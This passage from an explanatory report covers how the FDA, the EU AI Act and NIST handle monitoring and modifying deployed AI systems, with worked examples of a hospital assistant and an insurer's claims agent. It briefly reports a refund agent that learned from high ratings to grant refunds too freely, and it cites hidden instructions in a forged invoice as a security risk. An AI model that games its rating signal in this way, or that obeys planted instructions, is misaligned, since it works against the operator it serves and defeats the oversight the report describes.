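According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Device makers that used them would face the problems of model judges, including changes in a judge's behavior when its provider updates it.

Covington reports that a device maker that rents a model would still have to evaluate the finished device. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let makers detect a provider's updates and respond to them. The agency also suggests that model providers could voluntarily file information about their models with it, which device makers could then refer to in their applications. A provider that changed its serving software without telling customers would presumably not file that change either, unless its contract required it to.

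In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no precedent to follow.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of product, but its rules on monitoring and modification apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an outside body does the assessment.

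Under Article 72, the provider must then follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. That may be too short for the insurer, whose customers can take more than six months to win a complaint.

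Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. This is close to the American plan, but the Act does not prescribe a protocol for testing each change.

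The definition of substantial modification also applies to locked systems. A provider that replaces the model in one makes a substantial modification if it hadn't foreseen the change and the change affects compliance. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties.

Article 15 requires makers of continuously learning systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Shao and colleagues' refund agent shows a similar loop: it learned from high ratings to grant refunds too freely.

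The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates in force may therefore differ from those in the 2024 text, and can be confirmed in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

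### What NIST found missing

Neither the FDA nor the EU specifies how to detect drift, and the US standards institute NIST found no agreed method. Rao and colleagues held three workshops for NIST in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six kinds.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of claims decided correctly |
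| Operational | Is the service steady? | Time-outs in the repair-price tool |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Whether adjusters read the agent's reasons |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Instructions hidden in a forged invoice |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether refusal letters give the required reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | Refusals concentrated in poorer districts |

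Drift falls mainly under functionality. Labels for live cases often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Participants wanted to know how to set a baseline and how far a system can move from it before someone should act, and one asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Some changes become visible only after long, expensive tracking.

Participants asked more often how to measure functionality than what to measure, while for compliance they asked more often what to measure. The report records these problems but sets no method or threshold, so a company can't claim to follow it as it would a standard. The report also can't show which problem matters most, because it collects only what participants and papers happened to raise.

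### The rules applied to the two systems

Suppose both organisations operate in the US and the EU. It is uncertain whether the hospital's assistant is a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from its definition of a device, partly depending on whether clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation themselves. The assistant's links to guideline passages would make exclusion more likely. Covington notes that the FDA's 2026 paper leaves open which generative functions are devices. In the EU, the assistant would be high-risk if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess.

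If both regulators did treat it as a regulated device, the rules would probably work out like this.

| Change to the assistant | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline edition, planned in advance, passes its tests | No new application | No new assessment |
| Same edition, fails its tests | No release under the plan | New assessment if compliance suffers |
| New model that the plan does not mention | Probably a new application | New assessment if compliance suffers |
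| Patients may now ask questions directly | New application | New assessment |

The hospital would benefit from including a replacement model in its plan, since providers can retire snapshots on as little as 60 days' notice. This part of the plan is hard to write because the FDA asks how the maker will manage training data and retrain the model, and the hospital does neither. It can only describe how it will test whatever the provider offers next.

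Its 200 reference questions are too few for that. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate, but on 5% of questions only one of them is right. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, the new model would pass about one time in three. For a four-in-five chance of passing, the hospital needs about 770 questions. If the new model fails and the old one is retired, the hospital has to apply again or switch the assistant off.

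The insurer's claims agent changes far more often than the assistant, but neither the FDA's rules nor the AI Act is likely to require a plan or an assessment for it. The FDA does not regulate household insurance, and Annex III of the AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims. Other law still applies, such as the EU's data protection rules on fully automated decisions. If the insurer adapted the agent to price health insurance, the agent would be a high-risk system, and the insurer would need to anticipate its model upgrades, edited instructions and growing memory in the first assessment.

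### The argument over locking

The case for locking is that test results describe the version tested. If the hospital spends six months checking the assistant and then leaves it unchanged, the results still apply to the assistant nurses are using. Staff can treat any unexplained change in the answers as a fault to investigate, without having to work out whether somebody intended it. Every update puts these advantages at risk, and the tests used to check an update are often too small to catch moderate harm.

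The AI Act gives owners another reason to lock their systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An owner could therefore avoid new duties by leaving an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

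But locking also preserves every error the tests missed and any advice that has since gone out of date. Suppose nurses ask the assistant 200 questions a day, one in 20 concerns a dose that a regulator has just lowered, and correcting it takes five months because the hospital has to apply again. The assistant would give the old dose about 1,500 times. Staff could block questions about that drug, but strict locking would rule out that change too. The sepsis models that hospitals trained before 2016 had the same weakness, because their approved evidence was based on a definition of sepsis that doctors had stopped using.

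Locking therefore makes most sense for short periods. The hospital could freeze everything between quarterly updates, under a plan that already permits urgent dose corrections and names the pharmacist who approves them. A long lock would be worse for the insurer, because fraudsters would have months to learn what the agent misses. The insurer can still keep a locked copy of an old version to compare with the live one, for as long as the provider keeps the old model running.
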